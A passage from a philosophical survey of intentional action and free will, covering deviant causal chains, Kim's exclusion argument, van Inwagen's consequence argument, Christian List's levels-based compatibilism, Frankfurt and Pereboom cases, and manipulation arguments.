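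Philosophers call such cases deviant causal chains. Some involve events outside the body. In an example by Daniel Bennett, a man shoots at his enemy and misses, but the noise stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the enemy to death. In one by Roderick Chisholm, a nephew driving to his uncle's house to murder him accidentally runs over and kills a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. Alfred Mele and Paul Moser deal with these cases by requiring that the result come about roughly as the agent planned, which neither death did.

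The climber's case is harder, because opening one's hands does not normally take a plan. Mele proposes that an intention must cause the movement directly, without anything like an attack of nerves in between. But nerve signals and muscle contractions come between an intention and every ordinary movement, so the proposal needs a way to distinguish harmless intermediate steps from harmful ones.

Harry Frankfurt thought Davidson was looking at the wrong time, because what matters is whether the agent guides the movement while it is happening, whatever came before it. Other philosophers, including Christopher Peacocke and John Bishop, require the movement to be sensitive to the agent's reasons and information. A climber who was letting go of the rope on purpose would have opened his fingers wider if the rope had been sticky, and would have unfastened the safety latch if he had noticed that one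 held the rope to his harness. The frightened climber's hands would have done the same thing in either case.

This restores the error correction that the thermostat has and Davidson's theory lacked, but now the agent's reasons supply the goal. Even so, it may not be enough. A surgeon might read a paralysed patient's intentions from a scanner and stimulate her muscles to produce each movement she intends, correcting errors as he goes. Her arm responds to her reasons, but it is unclear whether she or the surgeon is moving it. If a small implant did the same work, most people would probably say that she was moving her arm.

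Yair Levy prefers to give up the search for a causal explanation and treat intentional action as a basic notion that cannot be built out of movements and mental causes. For Levy, intentional movements are those we can continue or stop at will. Mary, for example, can stop raising her arm to ask a question, but she can't stop herself from gasping. *From Freedom From to Freedom To* (2019) objects that this view does not explain where such control comes from.

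Davidson despaired of spelling out how reasons must cause an action, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy there is still no agreed solution. This counts against defining intentional action in terms of causes, but not against the claim that reasons cause actions, since the climber example shows only that reasons can cause other things too. *On deviant causal chains* (2009) defends the view that the causal theory needs no general criterion for telling deviant chains from normal ones.

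### Does the agent disappear?

Some philosophers think deviant chains are a symptom of a deeper mistake. If a desire and a belief cause an intention, and the intention causes Ruth's arm to go up, then a series of events has happened inside her, and it is hard to see what she did. A. I. Melden wrote that an agent in this position would be a "helpless victim" of whatever occurs in him. Davidson replied that this assumes every cause needs someone who does the causing. Ruth's reasons could cause her to raise her arm without anyone using them to push her. They were states of Ruth, and her acting consisted in their producing the movement in the right way.

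David Velleman accepted much of this account but thought it left something out. He imagined meeting an old friend to settle a small disagreement. The friend's remarks provoke him, he answers more and more sharply, and they part in anger. He later realises that he had resolved weeks before to end the friendship, and that this resolution made him speak so sharply. His motives caused what he said, yet he feels that the resolution acted through him. Velleman concluded that in full-blooded action, a motive that the agent cannot disown must play the part of the agent. He suggested the desire to act in accordance with reasons. Bratman gives this part to policies about which desires to treat as reasons, which help tie a person's life together over time.

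Mele thinks the problem is overstated. A desire could not be the agent, because agents deliberate and decide and desires do not. Velleman took part in the quarrel only half aware, but he did take part, and Mele says it would be better to speak of a shrinking agent than a disappearing one.

A more radical answer is that Ruth herself causes her action, and that this does not reduce to causation by events in her. Thomas Reid held a view of this kind in the eighteenth century, and Chisholm revived it in 1964. C. D. Broad raised an objection about timing. Ruth has existed for forty years, so her existence can't explain why her arm went up at 8.42. Something must have changed at about that time, such as her seeing the bus, and then that change seems to be the cause. Randolph Clarke adds that a thing has its causal powers because of its properties, as a stone breaks a window because of its mass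 and speed. Defenders of agent causation can reply that Ruth exercises her power in response to what she sees. But they still need to explain what exercising that power consists in, and the causal theory explains more on this point, despite its difficulty with the climber cases.

### Is there any work left for an intention?

Jaegwon Kim's exclusion argument threatens the causal theory from another direction. Suppose Ruth raises her arm to stop the number 12 bus. The argument runs roughly as follows:

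1. Her arm's going up is a physical event, and it has a sufficient physical cause, a state of her brain.
2. Her intention depends on that brain state but is not identical with it, because a slightly different pattern of activity could have realised the same intention.
3. Apart from rare coincidences, as when two marksmen hit a victim at once, an event does not have two separate sufficient causes.
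4. So her intention did not cause her arm to go up.

The argument does not depend on determinism. Even if the brain state fixes only how likely the movement is, the intention still seems to have nothing left to contribute.

Davidson would have rejected the second step, since he held that each mental event is itself a physical event. Critics replied that this doesn't show that the event has its effects because of its mental properties. In Fred Dretske's example, a soprano shatters a glass by singing a high note. The words she sings have a meaning, but the sound would have shattered the glass even if they had meant nothing.

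List, in *The Naturalistic Case for Free Will*, replies by asking what a cause is. In the sciences that study people, a cause is normally a factor that makes a systematic difference to its effect when other factors are held fixed. James Woodward developed this idea, and List and Peter Menzies applied it to Kim's argument in 2009. Let $C$ be the candidate cause and $E$ the effect. $C$ makes the difference to $E$ if two counterfactuals are true:

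$$C \;\Box\!\!\rightarrow E \qquad\text{and}\qquad \neg C \;\Box\!\!\rightarrow \neg E.$$

The first means that if $C$ were present, $E$ would occur, both in the actual case and in others very like it. The second means that if $C$ were absent, $E$ would not occur.

Two counterfactuals are true of Ruth's intention to raise her arm. If she intends to raise it in a situation much like the actual one, it goes up, even if a few neurons fire a little earlier or later. If she had not intended to raise it, perhaps because she saw that the bus was a number 14, it would have stayed by her side.

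If the exact state of Ruth's brain, down to the timing of every neuron, were present, her arm would go up, so the first counterfactual is true. The smallest change that would remove that state is a delay of a thousandth of a second in one neuron. With that delay, Ruth would still have intended to stop the bus and her arm would still have gone up, so the second counterfactual is false. On this account, the exact brain state was enough for the movement, but the intention, not that state, made the difference. Kim's argument assumes that being sufficient for an effect makes a state the cause that excludes all others.

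List uses taxi drivers to show what an explanation would lose without intentions. One driver takes him to Victoria on Monday and another takes him to King's Cross on Tuesday. The two journeys have almost nothing useful in common physically, but we can easily explain both by saying that each driver understood where List wanted to go and intended to take him there. List uses a similar distinction between the physical level and the level of intentions to defend the claim that agents have alternatives.

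One of several objections is that making a difference isn't the same as producing something. A gardener's failure to water the plants makes a difference to whether they die, but nothing passes from the gardener to the plants. Kim thought of causation as production. Someone who agrees with him will say that the brain state moved the arm, and that the counterfactuals show only that intentions are a good guide to when the arm will move.

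A second complaint is that the comparison is unfair because it sets an intention against a single, far too exact brain state. Nobody thinks that a neuroscientist's explanation would mention the timing of every neuron. A fairer rival would be a broader pattern of activity, shared by all the ways in which Ruth's brain could realise this intention. That pattern passes both tests, so the intention again has a physical rival. A defender can reply that the pattern and the intention both make the difference without competing, but that means rejecting the third step of Kim's argument directly.

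The second counterfactual can also be false when nobody disputes the cause. Suppose Ruth's intention caused her arm to go up, but a friend was standing beside her, ready to lift the arm if Ruth didn't. The arm would then have gone up even without the intention. On Woodward's approach, we consider instead what would have happened if Ruth had lacked the intention and the friend had still done nothing. We then have to specify carefully which facts may be held fixed.

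The difference-making reply is most convincing as an account of explanation. Anyone who wants to know why Ruth's arm went up, or how to stop it from going up next time, needs to know about her intention and can ignore the thousandth of a second. Whether the intention also produces the movement, in Kim's sense, depends on whether causation is anything more than patterns of this kind. Philosophers disagree about that for reasons that have nothing to do with minds.

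### Causes that only make an act likelier

This version of difference-making requires the act to follow whenever the intention is present, but people are not that reliable. Davidson pointed out that someone can want a result, believe that a certain act is the best way to get it, and still fail to connect the desire with the belief.

In her 1971 lecture *Causality and Determination*, Anscombe argued that an effect comes from its cause, whether or not the cause necessitates it. If you catch a disease after a single contact with someone who has it, you caught it from that person, even though your doctor could not have told you beforehand that you were bound to catch it, and perhaps you were not.

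The forgetful man who intends to post his bills on the way to work makes a good example. Suppose that he posts them on 80 out of 100 mornings when he sets out intending to, and on 10 out of 100 when he has no such intention but happens to notice them in his bag:

$$P(\text{posts}\mid\text{intends})=0.8,\qquad P(\text{posts}\mid\text{does not intend})=0.1.$$

These figures don't yet show that the intention is a cause. Perhaps his wife sometimes leaves the bills on top of his keys, and this both gives him the intention and reminds him at the postbox. To rule that out, one would compare mornings with and without the intention, matched by whether she left the bills there. If the gap between 0.8 and 0.1 remains, and no other common cause explains it, the intention raises the chance of his posting the bills eightfold.

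The figures also give an idea of how often a success depends on the intention. Assume that intending to post the bills never prevents him from posting them when he otherwise would have. Then about 10 of the 80 successes would have happened anyway, and the share that depends on the intention is

$$\frac{0.8-0.1}{0.8}=0.875.$$

If he posts the bills this morning after intending to, the odds are seven to one that he would not have done so without the intention. (If his behaviour is truly undetermined, there may be no fact about what he would have done on a particular morning, and the figure then holds only for the whole series of mornings.) The intention therefore explains why he posts his bills much more often on some mornings than on others, and what his reason was when he does post them. It would still explain something if it raised the chance of his posting them only from 0.01 to 0.3. Similarly,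 contact with an infectious person explains why someone caught a disease, even though most people who have a single contact may escape it.

A man's intention to post his bills doesn't explain the mornings when he fails to post them. Suppose he intends to post bills on both Tuesday and Wednesday, but posts them on Tuesday and walks past the postbox on Wednesday. If his phone rang on Wednesday, that may explain the difference. If the two mornings were alike in every respect until he reached the postbox, nothing earlier explains the difference, though he still posted the bills on Tuesday because he intended to. The luck objection starts from cases like this.

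## If an agent's behaviour is determined, does the agent still choose?

If determinism is true, some earlier difference explains why the forgetful man posts his bills on Tuesday but walks past the postbox on Wednesday. Earlier conditions would also determine every decision anyone makes. On Monday Ruth compared the train with the coach and decided on the train. If the laws of nature and the state of the world a million years ago entailed that she would, it is hard to see in what sense she could have decided on the coach.

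Van Inwagen's consequence argument for incompatibilism is that, if determinism is true, our acts are consequences of the past and the laws of nature, and neither of these is up to us. His formal version of the argument, from 1983, shows exactly which claims a compatibilist has to deny.

Let $\mathrm{N}p$ mean that $p$ is true and that no one has, or ever had, any choice about whether it is. The rule Alpha allows us to infer $\mathrm{N}p$ from $\Box p$, which means that nobody has a choice about what is logically necessary. The rule Beta allows us to infer $\mathrm{N}q$ from $\mathrm{N}p$ and $\mathrm{N}(p \supset q)$, where $\supset$ means "if … then". For example, if nobody has a choice about whether a storm is coming, or about whether the trains will stop if it comes, then nobody has a choice about whether the trains will stop.

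Now let $P_0$ describe the whole world at a time before anyone had a choice about anything, let $L$ be the laws of nature, and let $P$ be any truth, such as that Ruth takes the train. Gustafsson sets out the standard version in *A Strengthening of the Consequence Argument for Incompatibilism* (2017):

1. $\Box((P_0 \wedge L) \supset P)$. This follows from determinism.
2. $\Box(P_0 \supset (L \supset P))$. This rearranges line 1.
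3. $\mathrm{N}(P_0 \supset (L \supset P))$, from line 2 by Alpha.
4. $\mathrm{N}P_0$. Premise: the past is fixed. *Some compatibilists deny this.*
5. $\mathrm{N}(L \supset P)$, from lines 3 and 4 by Beta.
6. $\mathrm{N}L$. Premise: the laws are fixed. *Other compatibilists deny this.*
7. $\mathrm{N}P$, from lines 5 and 6 by Beta.

So if determinism is true, Ruth never had a choice about taking the train. Since few people dispute Alpha, a compatibilist who thinks she did have a choice must reject line 4, line 6 or Beta.

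In *No Easy Compatibilism*, Cyr and Gilley (2025) call those who reject line 4 multiple-pasts compatibilists. On this view Ruth could have taken the coach, and if she had, the past would have been different all the way back. She has no power to change the past; a world in which she takes the coach has a different history.

Local-miracle compatibilists reject line 6. They say that if Ruth had taken the coach, the past would have been the same until shortly before her decision, when some small event would have happened that the actual laws rule out. David Lewis, who defended this view, agreed that nobody can break a law of nature by causing an exception to it. He claimed only that Ruth could have done something that would have required an exception beforehand. Van Inwagen replied that this still makes free will depend on an ability to perform miracles. Cyr and Gilley think that both views have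 a drawback, because the past and the laws do seem to limit what we can do now.

There is also an objection to Beta. Suppose Ruth had a fair coin in her pocket and never tossed it. She had no choice about its not landing heads, since she couldn't have made it land heads, and the same goes for its not landing tails. Alpha and Beta together then imply that she had no choice about its landing neither heads nor tails. But she did have a choice, because she could have tossed it.

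Defenders of the argument can avoid this result by changing what "no choice" means. In *Van Inwagen's Consequence Argument*, Sider gives his students a definition on which a truth is unalterable if nothing anyone has ever been able to do *might* have made it false. Tossing the coin might have made it land heads, so the fact that it didn't land heads was alterable, and the counterexample fails. The past and the laws still look unalterable on this definition. McKenna, in *A timid response to the consequence argument*, makes the more modest complaint that nobody has given Beta good support. In his view, the examples that might persuade someone who isn't already an incompatibilist don't support it well enough.

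### She would have, if she had chosen to

An older reply concerns the meaning of "could". Hobbes, Hume, G. E. Moore and A. J. Ayer all defended some version of the conditional analysis, on which

> Ruth could have taken the coach = if Ruth had chosen to take the coach, she would have taken it.

The sentence on the right is true even if determinism is true, because the coach was running, it had seats, and Ruth had the fare. The sentence would have been false if she had been in prison. This seems to be the difference people usually care about when they ask whether someone could have acted otherwise.

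If the conditional analysis is right, the consequence argument must fail at line 4 or line 6. The actual past and laws together rule out Ruth's taking the coach, so if she would have taken it had she chosen to, then the past or the laws would have been different had she made that choice. Compatibilists who accept the analysis therefore still have to decide between multiple pasts and small miracles.

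Its best-known difficulty is a counterexample that Keith Lehrer published in 1968. Someone offers a man a bowl of red sweets. The man has a pathological horror of them, perhaps because they remind him of drops of blood, and he cannot choose to take one. If he did choose to, nothing would stop him from taking one. So the conditional is true, but he could not have taken a sweet.

Adding the condition that he must also have been able to choose to take a sweet leaves another "able" to explain. If it means that he would have chosen to take one if he had chosen to choose to, the same problem arises for that earlier choice.

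Michael Smith, Michael Fara and Kadri Vihvelin have tried to do better by comparing abilities to dispositions such as fragility. A glass packed in foam is still fragile, even though it won't break there. Ruth has the ability to choose the coach in response to reasons, and she keeps it on Monday, when the reasons favour the train. The man with the sweets has lost the corresponding ability, which explains why his horror excuses him and determinism as such does not. An incompatibilist can accept this and still object that it concerns the wrong kind of ability. A good swimmer tied to a chair still knows how to swim, but she can't swim now. The question about Ruth was whether she could have chosen the coach on that Monday, with everything as it was.

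### Two futures from one state of mind

Christian List also rejects the conditional analysis, because he thinks it weakens the idea that more than one course of action is really open to an agent. He accepts that free will requires alternatives and that "possible" needs no special reading, but he denies that physical determinism removes those alternatives.

His reason is that determinism is relative to a level of description. Suppose a system has four physical states, numbered 1 to 4, and each state has only one possible next state. Suppose also that states 1 and 2 are indistinguishable at the psychological level, because in both Ruth has the same beliefs and desires and is still undecided.

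| Physical state now | Physical state next | State of mind now | State of mind next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | Undecided | Settled on the train |
| 2 | 4 | Undecided | Settled on the coach |
| 3 | 3 | Settled on the train | Settled on the train |
| 4 | 4 | Settled on the coach | Settled on the coach |

Each physical state has exactly one successor, so the system is deterministic at the physical level. The undecided state of mind has two:

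$$\text{undecided} \rightarrow \{\text{settled on the train},\ \text{settled on the coach}\}.$$

The psychological level is therefore indeterministic, even though every psychological difference requires a physical one. List uses "agentially possible" for what an agent can do given its state as psychology describes it. While Ruth is undecided, choosing the train and choosing the coach are both agentially possible for her.

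The result depends on how one groups the states. If psychology distinguished only "undecided" (1 and 2) from "decided" (3 and 4), each state of mind would have one successor, and the system would be deterministic at both levels. There could also be chance in the physics but not in the psychology. This would happen if state 1 led to 3 or 4 by pure chance, and the agent had decided to take the train in both 3 and 4.

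List uses this to argue against what he calls a linking thesis, that if only one future is physically possible, then only one course of action is possible for the agent. He concludes in *What's wrong with the consequence argument* (2019) that van Inwagen's argument rests on a category mistake, since it mixes claims about physics with claims about what agents have a choice about.

The mixing itself seems harmless. Cyr and Gilley point out that people can sensibly ask whether anyone has a choice about there being beer in the fridge, or an electron in a particle collider. Someone may well have a choice about the electron, for instance if pressing a button puts it there. Birch (2020), in *Free Will and the Cross-Level Consequence Argument*, gives the example of a person who says she can try to stop a virus from spreading but can't stop it from mutating. What she says is true, and a mutation is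 a physical event.

### Is this more than ignorance?

An observer who knows that Ruth is undecided, but not whether she is in state 1 or state 2, can't say what she will do. If the observer learns that she is in state 1, they know that she will take the train. The second possible future therefore seems to have come only from the observer's incomplete information, like the apparent randomness in the railway company's count of passengers who miss the 9.15.

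List replies that indeterminism at the psychological level is defined only by what psychological states lead to, not by physical states. Pointing out that state 1 fixes the future just repeats that the system is deterministic at the physical level, which he has already granted. He adds that nobody knows whether there is a most fundamental level. He and Marcus Pivato have shown that an endless series of levels, alternating between deterministic and indeterministic, is coherent. In such a world, it would make no sense to ask whether things are "really" determined.

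He is right that the branching in the table is an objective fact. Even an observer who knew everything would agree that the undecided state of mind sometimes leads to the train and sometimes to the coach. But this is a fact about a kind of state, and Ruth wanted to know about one Monday. Scratch cards are similar. It is an objective fact that cards of one design include winners and losers, and that the design doesn't settle which a particular card is. But if the foil on your card covers a losing pattern, you still couldn't win with it.

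Cyr and Gilley make the same point against List. On Monday, Ruth's being undecided consisted in state 1. It could have consisted in state 2, and then she would have gone by coach. For her to take the coach, then, the physical past would have had to be different, so List has implicitly given up the fixity of the past, like the multiple-pasts compatibilists, without saying why this is any more acceptable in his version. Sekatskaya (2024), in *Supervenient fixity and agential possibilities*, notes that rejecting a fixity premise is the strategy compatibilists can use against any version of the consequence argument, and that List's own objections to it assume that agential possibilities give the agent real alternatives.

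Birch locates the assumption in a definition. List counts a future as open to an agent if it shares the agent's *psychological* past. Whether the physical past also limits what she can do is exactly what compatibilists and incompatibilists disagree about, so List's model describes compatibilism and can't be an argument for it. Birch then rebuilds the consequence argument with both levels in it. Let $p_0$ be the initial physical state, $l$ the physical laws, $\Psi$ the mapping that says which physical states amount to which states of mind, and $a$ the agent's later state. Determinism and the mapping give

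$$\Box((p_0 \wedge l \wedge \Psi) \rightarrow a).$$

In the toy system, if Ruth starts in state 1, state 1 always leads to state 3, and being in state 3 is being settled on the train, then she will be settled on the train. She has no choice about the starting state, the transitions or the mapping. By Alpha and Beta, she has no choice about settling on the train.

The new argument requires that whatever is possible for an agent is also physically possible, given the physical past. Birch admits that a compatibilist can reject this premise. But doing so means making a substantial claim about what people can do, which the table of states does not support. Any support for that claim must come from List's reason for taking the psychological level seriously.

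### Do useful alternatives have to be real?

That reason is an indispensability argument. Our best explanations of human behaviour have to treat people as choosing among several possible actions. If something is indispensable to our best explanations, and the rest of science doesn't conflict with it, we have good grounds, for now, to think it is real. Physicists believe in electrons on these grounds. Particle physics doesn't mention unemployment, but nobody takes that as a reason to doubt that unemployment exists.

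The psychologist Cory Clark rejected the first premise in *Free Will: Real or Illusion*, a 2020 debate with List and Gregg Caruso. Clark said social scientists explain why someone orders tea by looking for what led her to want it, such as her genes, her culture or the time of day. If all of that were the same and she might still have ordered coffee, the difference would be noise, which wouldn't help explain her order. List answered that having an option is different from being unpredictable. He practically never drinks alcohol, and his friends can predict that he will order water, but each time he goes to a restaurant, he could order wine.

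Another objection is that the theories may need only options that people *believe* they have. List points out that economists distinguish the options open to a buyer from the smaller set she considers. Suppose a neighbour would have driven Ruth to her sister's, but Ruth never thought to ask. An economist would say that Ruth overlooked an option, which makes sense only if she can have an option she hasn't thought of.

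This shows that options are not imaginary, but not that they have to be alternatives in the sense incompatibilists care about. The Tileworld program described earlier prefers a 12-point hole to a 20-point hole because the first is nearer. An engineer explaining what it did has to mention both holes, their values and their distances. Yet the program's stored beliefs and plans, together with its rules, fix which hole it selects, so there is no branching even at the level of its "psychology". The explanation works as long as the program would have gone to the other hole if its calculation had favoured it. The lift that Ruth overlooked may be an option in the same conditional sense.

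*Compatibilist Libertarianism* (Wright, 2022) raises a further difficulty. Decision theorists try to model how people act, given what they want and believe, not whether they deserve blame for it. Their theories may well commit us to alternatives of some kind, but they don't guarantee that having such alternatives gives a person enough control to be morally responsible. Everyday psychology does connect blame with being able to do otherwise, but appealing to it doesn't obviously help, because its success at predicting what people do is no evidence that it is right about when they deserve blame.

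List's account explains how someone can truthfully say "Ruth could have taken the coach" without knowing or caring about the state of her neurons, and why neuroscience will not show such everyday remarks to be mistaken. His case against the consequence argument is weaker because it requires denying that the physical past limits what people can do, and usefulness in explanation doesn't justify this denial.

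### Control without alternatives

In 1521, when the church demanded that Martin Luther renounce his criticisms, he is supposed to have said, "Here I stand; I can do no other." Daniel Dennett took the remark literally and concluded that an act can be fully a person's own even when he has no alternative. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, instead takes the remark to mean that Luther could have recanted, but only by abandoning his values, which he wasn't prepared to do.

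Harry Frankfurt constructed a case in 1969 that leaves less room for this. Black wants Jones to perform a certain act, but will interfere only if he has to. He waits until Jones is about to make up his mind. If Jones were going to decide against the act, Black would make him decide in favour, in later versions by means of a device in Jones's brain. Jones decides on the act for his own reasons, and Black does nothing. Jones couldn't have avoided deciding as he did, but Black played no part in what happened, so it seems that Jones is as responsible as he would have been without Black.

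If that is right, it refutes the principle that people are morally responsible for what they did only if they could have done otherwise. A compatibilist could then accept the whole consequence argument and still deny that its conclusion matters for responsibility.

Robert Kane, David Widerker and Carl Ginet answered with a dilemma about how Black knows when to step in. Suppose Jones always blushes shortly before deciding in favour of such acts, and Black watches for the blush. If the blush, or whatever produces it, determines the decision, the example is one in which Jones's decision is determined, and no incompatibilist will agree that he is responsible. If the blush is only a fairly reliable sign, Jones might blush and still decide against the act, so he had an alternative.

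Derk Pereboom designed a case to escape the dilemma, and Caruso (2014) describes it in his summary of Pereboom's *Free Will, Agency, and Meaning in Life*. Joe is thinking of claiming a tax deduction to which he isn't entitled. He is so selfish that only moral reasons could stop him, and only if he first gave them a certain amount of attention. He can give them that much attention whenever he likes, and doing so would still leave him free to decide either way. But a neuroscientist has secretly implanted a device that would detect this level of attention and immediately make him decide to cheat. Joe cheats without ever giving the moral reasons that much attention.

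Here the sign that would trigger the device is something Joe must do before he can decide against cheating, so the device never has to predict his decision. Nor does his inattention at any moment determine that he will cheat, because he could start paying attention a moment later. Joe does have an alternative. He could have thought harder about morality, and then the device would have taken over and he would not have been to blame. But he had no idea of this, and Pereboom argues that an alternative can explain someone's blameworthiness only if the person had some awareness that taking it would let him avoid blame. Someone who thinks blame requires an alternative can reply that Joe is really to blame for failing to think about whether he was doing wrong, which he could have avoided. This reply is plausible enough that Joe's case doesn't settle the dispute.

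Philosophers who drop the requirement that an agent have alternatives must explain what control consists in. In 1971 Frankfurt suggested that a person acts freely when the desire that moves him is the one he wants to be moved by. A willing drug addict meets this condition, unlike an unwilling one. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza proposed in 1998 that the process leading to the act must be responsive to reasons. Roughly, an agent using that process must recognise reasons for acting otherwise in an intelligible pattern, and must act otherwise in at least some situations where there is enough reason to.

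In Jones's case, the test applies to the process that actually produced his decision, which was ordinary deliberation. With Black standing by, Jones would have done the same thing whatever reasons he had. But without Black, Jones's deliberation would have led him to decide differently if he had had a strong reason against the act. If Black's device had produced the decision, no reason would have made any difference. Ruth's choice of the train passes the same test, since she would have taken the coach if the railway had been on strike. It passes whether or not determinism is true, because the test depends on what she would have done if her reasons had been different. Fischer and Ravizza added that the process must be the agent's own, which depends partly on how he came to have it. This matters when somebody else has arranged for an agent to reason as he does.

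### Agents whose intentions others designed

The kind of responsibility in dispute is what Pereboom calls basic desert, which means deserving to suffer just because of what one has done. Following Kant, he imagines someone who has murdered everyone else on a remote island and will never reform. Punishing the murderer would deter nobody and improve nothing, yet many people still feel that he deserves to suffer. Pereboom denies that anyone has the control that basic desert requires. He accepts holding people responsible in order to reform them or to repair relationships, and he thinks that determinism is compatible with that.

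Pereboom's argument against compatibilism uses four versions of one story. In each, Professor Plum deliberates, then decides to kill White for personal gain and does so. The decision is in character because he is often selfish, though he sometimes acts for moral reasons. The desire that moves him is not irresistible, and he wants to be moved by it. If he had expected worse consequences for himself, he would have decided against the murder. He therefore satisfies Hume's and Frankfurt's conditions for free action, and at least the responsiveness to reasons that Fischer and Ravizza require. The versions differ only in what made him reason so selfishly.

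| Case | What determines how Plum reasons | Did anyone else foresee the murder? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Neuroscientists press a button just before he begins to deliberate | Yes |
| 2 | Neuroscientists programmed him at the beginning of his life | Yes |
| 3 | His community trained him before he was able to resist | No |
| 4 | He had a normal upbringing in a deterministic universe | No |

Pereboom thinks most people will say that Plum doesn't deserve blame in Case 1. The main difference in Case 2 is that the interference happened decades earlier, and it would be odd if a delay made him responsible. In Case 3, training by a community replaces the scientists' programming. In Case 4, there is no special training, and Plum's decision has only ordinary causes. If none of these differences matters, Plum isn't responsible in Case 4 either. According to Pereboom, the best explanation of all four verdicts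 is that factors beyond Plum's control determined his decision.

In Alfred Mele's zygote argument (2006), Diana, a goddess in a deterministic universe, wants a certain event to happen in thirty years' time. She works out from the universe's laws and present state that if she assembles a particular zygote, atom by atom, in a woman called Mary, it will grow into a man who brings that event about. She does so and never interferes again. The man, Ernie, is sane and self-controlled. Thirty years later he does what Diana planned, having judged on careful reflection that he ought to do it. The argument's first premise is that Ernie isn't responsible for this action, because of how Diana produced him. The second is that his origin doesn't differ in any way that matters from that of an ordinary zygote in a deterministic universe. If both premises are true, nobody in such a universe is responsible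 for anything. Mele doesn't commit to either compatibilism or incompatibilism.

Ernie is a harder case for compatibilists than Plum in Case 1. They might say that the button bypasses Plum's own way of reasoning, so the process on that occasion is not really his. But Ernie has had only one way of reasoning, which he developed as he grew up.

### Do designers make a difference?

The natural reply is that Plum and Ernie seem unfree because somebody else is using them, whereas in ordinary life there is no hidden planner. In the table, this reply separates Case 2 from Case 3.

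The idea of difference-making can make the reply more precise. Suppose the neuroscientists are intent on White's death and would have programmed Plum differently if he had been born with a gentler temperament. Then the murder depends more on their intention than on anything about Plum, because White would have died even if Plum had been born gentler, but not if they had intended otherwise. Blind causes don't compensate in this way, so in an ordinary deterministic world, a gentler Plum might well have let White live. Oisín Deery and Eddy Nahmias have defended compatibilism along these lines.

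Pereboom replies by replacing the neuroscientists with a machine that came into existence by accident and does to Plum exactly what they did in Case 1 or Case 2. He thinks Plum would still not be responsible, and concludes that the designers didn't matter. This is convincing for Case 1, where a sudden outside influence takes over someone's reasoning much as a brain tumour might, but less so for Case 2. A machine that accidentally gives a baby a tendency to selfishness is hard to tell apart from unlucky genes, and someone who thinks people with unlucky genes can still be responsible will say the same about this Plum.

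But the reply from design has a weakness even when no machines are involved, because Diana makes her plan only once. If she had died right after assembling the zygote, nobody would have been there to correct for changes, and what Ernie did would have depended on his character as much as anyone's does. Yet to many people he still seems not to be responsible. They may be reacting only to the fact that somebody planned his life, but then a compatibilist must explain why her plan should matter if it left Ernie with the same abilities as everyone else.

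Michael McKenna's bolder reply accepts that the cases don't differ and runs the argument backwards. He starts with Case 4, where Plum is an ordinary person in a deterministic world. McKenna says it isn't clear at the outset that such a person is not responsible, since that is what the debate is about. If there is no relevant difference between Case 4 and Case 3, it isn't clear that Plum is not responsible in Case 3 either, and so on back to Case 1. Philosophers call this a hard-line reply, while a soft-line reply holds that Plum is responsible in some of the cases and not in others.

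Pereboom objects that McKenna treats the question as closed too early. Someone undecided about Case 4 can either conclude that the matter is unclear and refuse to let further examples count, or suspend judgement and stay open to evidence. The second attitude is more reasonable for someone who has only just begun to think about determinism, and Case 1 might then be the evidence that decides the question for them.

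Even so, someone who starts out undecided about Case 4 and nearly certain that Plum is innocent in Case 1 should move towards Pereboom. Someone who is more confident that ordinary people deserve praise and blame than that Plum is innocent in Case 1 should move towards McKenna. The hard-line reply is easiest to accept for Ernie, who has lived a full life and made up his own mind, and hardest for Plum in Case 1, whose deliberation changed because a stranger had just pressed a button. A compatibilist can combine the replies by treating Case 1 as a takeover of Plum's reasoning and accepting that he is responsible from Case 2 onwards. Pereboom would object that the length of the delay between the manipulation and the act can't matter. But during those years Plum learns, acts, regrets some of what he does and sometimes corrects it, using the same way of reasoning that he later uses about White.

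According to a related argument, which involves no manipulators, people's characters and the acts that come from them are a matter of luck, because people don't choose their genes or their parents. List discusses a bank robber who had a difficult childhood and kept bad company. Holding him responsible only if he is also responsible for the states of mind that led to the robbery, and for the earlier states that led to those, would set a condition that nobody could meet. List thinks the robber's history may reduce his guilt without removing it. Caruso accepts that nobody could meet the condition, and concludes that nobody deserves blame in the basic sense.

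Plum and Ernie both form intentions in these examples. They deliberate, decide what to do and do it, and an explanation of White's death would have to include Plum's decision. Caruso, who denies free will, agreed in his debate with List that people pursue goals and that their intentions sometimes cause their actions. If choosing means using one's own reasoning to settle on one of several acts one has considered, a determined agent can choose. The disagreement is about whether such an agent could also have done otherwise, or deserves praise or blame, as people usually assume of someone who chooses.

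### What philosophers and other people think

Compatibilism is the majority view among philosophers, but not the consensus. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, about 59 per cent of respondents accepted it or leaned towards it, about 19 per cent favoured libertarianism, and about 11 per cent thought there is no free will.

Non-philosophers' answers depend a good deal on how the question is asked. In 2007 Shaun Nichols and Joshua Knobe described a universe in which earlier events completely cause everything that happens, including every decision. When they asked in general terms whether anyone there could be fully morally responsible, 86 per cent of participants said no. When they described a man in that universe who burns down his house with his wife and children inside to be with his secretary, 72 per cent said he was fully responsible. Some psychologists argue that the abstract question leads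 people to misunderstand determinism, and others that the horror of the crime distorts their judgement.

List cites a 2025 study by Carstensen and colleagues to support his claim that people ordinarily picture a free choice as a fork in the road, where the agent could go either way. This evidence counts against compatibilists who say that alternatives were never part of the ordinary idea. But people can picture a fork without specifying what has to stay the same when they imagine taking the other road. For example, Ruth can picture herself on the coach without asking whether, in that picture, the past is exactly as it was.

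## Can an agent that believes in determinism deliberate rationally?

Suppose Ruth believes in determinism and is deciding between the train and the coach. Several philosophers hold that she contradicts herself. As a determinist, she believes the past and the laws of nature leave only one of the two journeys possible, but she would not compare them unless she believed both were possible. This charge is about whether her beliefs are consistent, so unlike the consequence argument, it could succeed even if determinism is false.

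Richard Taylor argued that you can't deliberate about an act unless you think it is up to you whether you do it, and that you can't think this if you believe conditions beyond your control already determine what you will choose. Peter van Inwagen concluded that people who reject free will condemn themselves to "a life of perpetual logical inconsistency", because they contradict their own theory whenever they act deliberately. He thought every philosopher who had considered deliberation agreed that you can't deliberate about an act unless you believe you can perform it. Levy denies this in *Closing the door on the belief in ability thesis*.

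Ruth's belief in determinism may not conflict with her deliberating, although it seems to. As Kapitan (1986) points out in *Deliberation and the Presumption of Open Alternatives*, a determinist believes that *whatever* she will do is already determined. Ruth need not believe of the train, or of the coach, that she is determined to take it, just as someone who knows that a raffle's winning ticket has been drawn need not believe of any particular ticket that it won. So she contradicts herself only if deliberating commits her to the further belief that nothing up to now determines which option she will choose. Kapitan suspects that this commitment seems obvious partly because "she doesn't believe it is determined" is easy to confuse with "she believes it is not determined".

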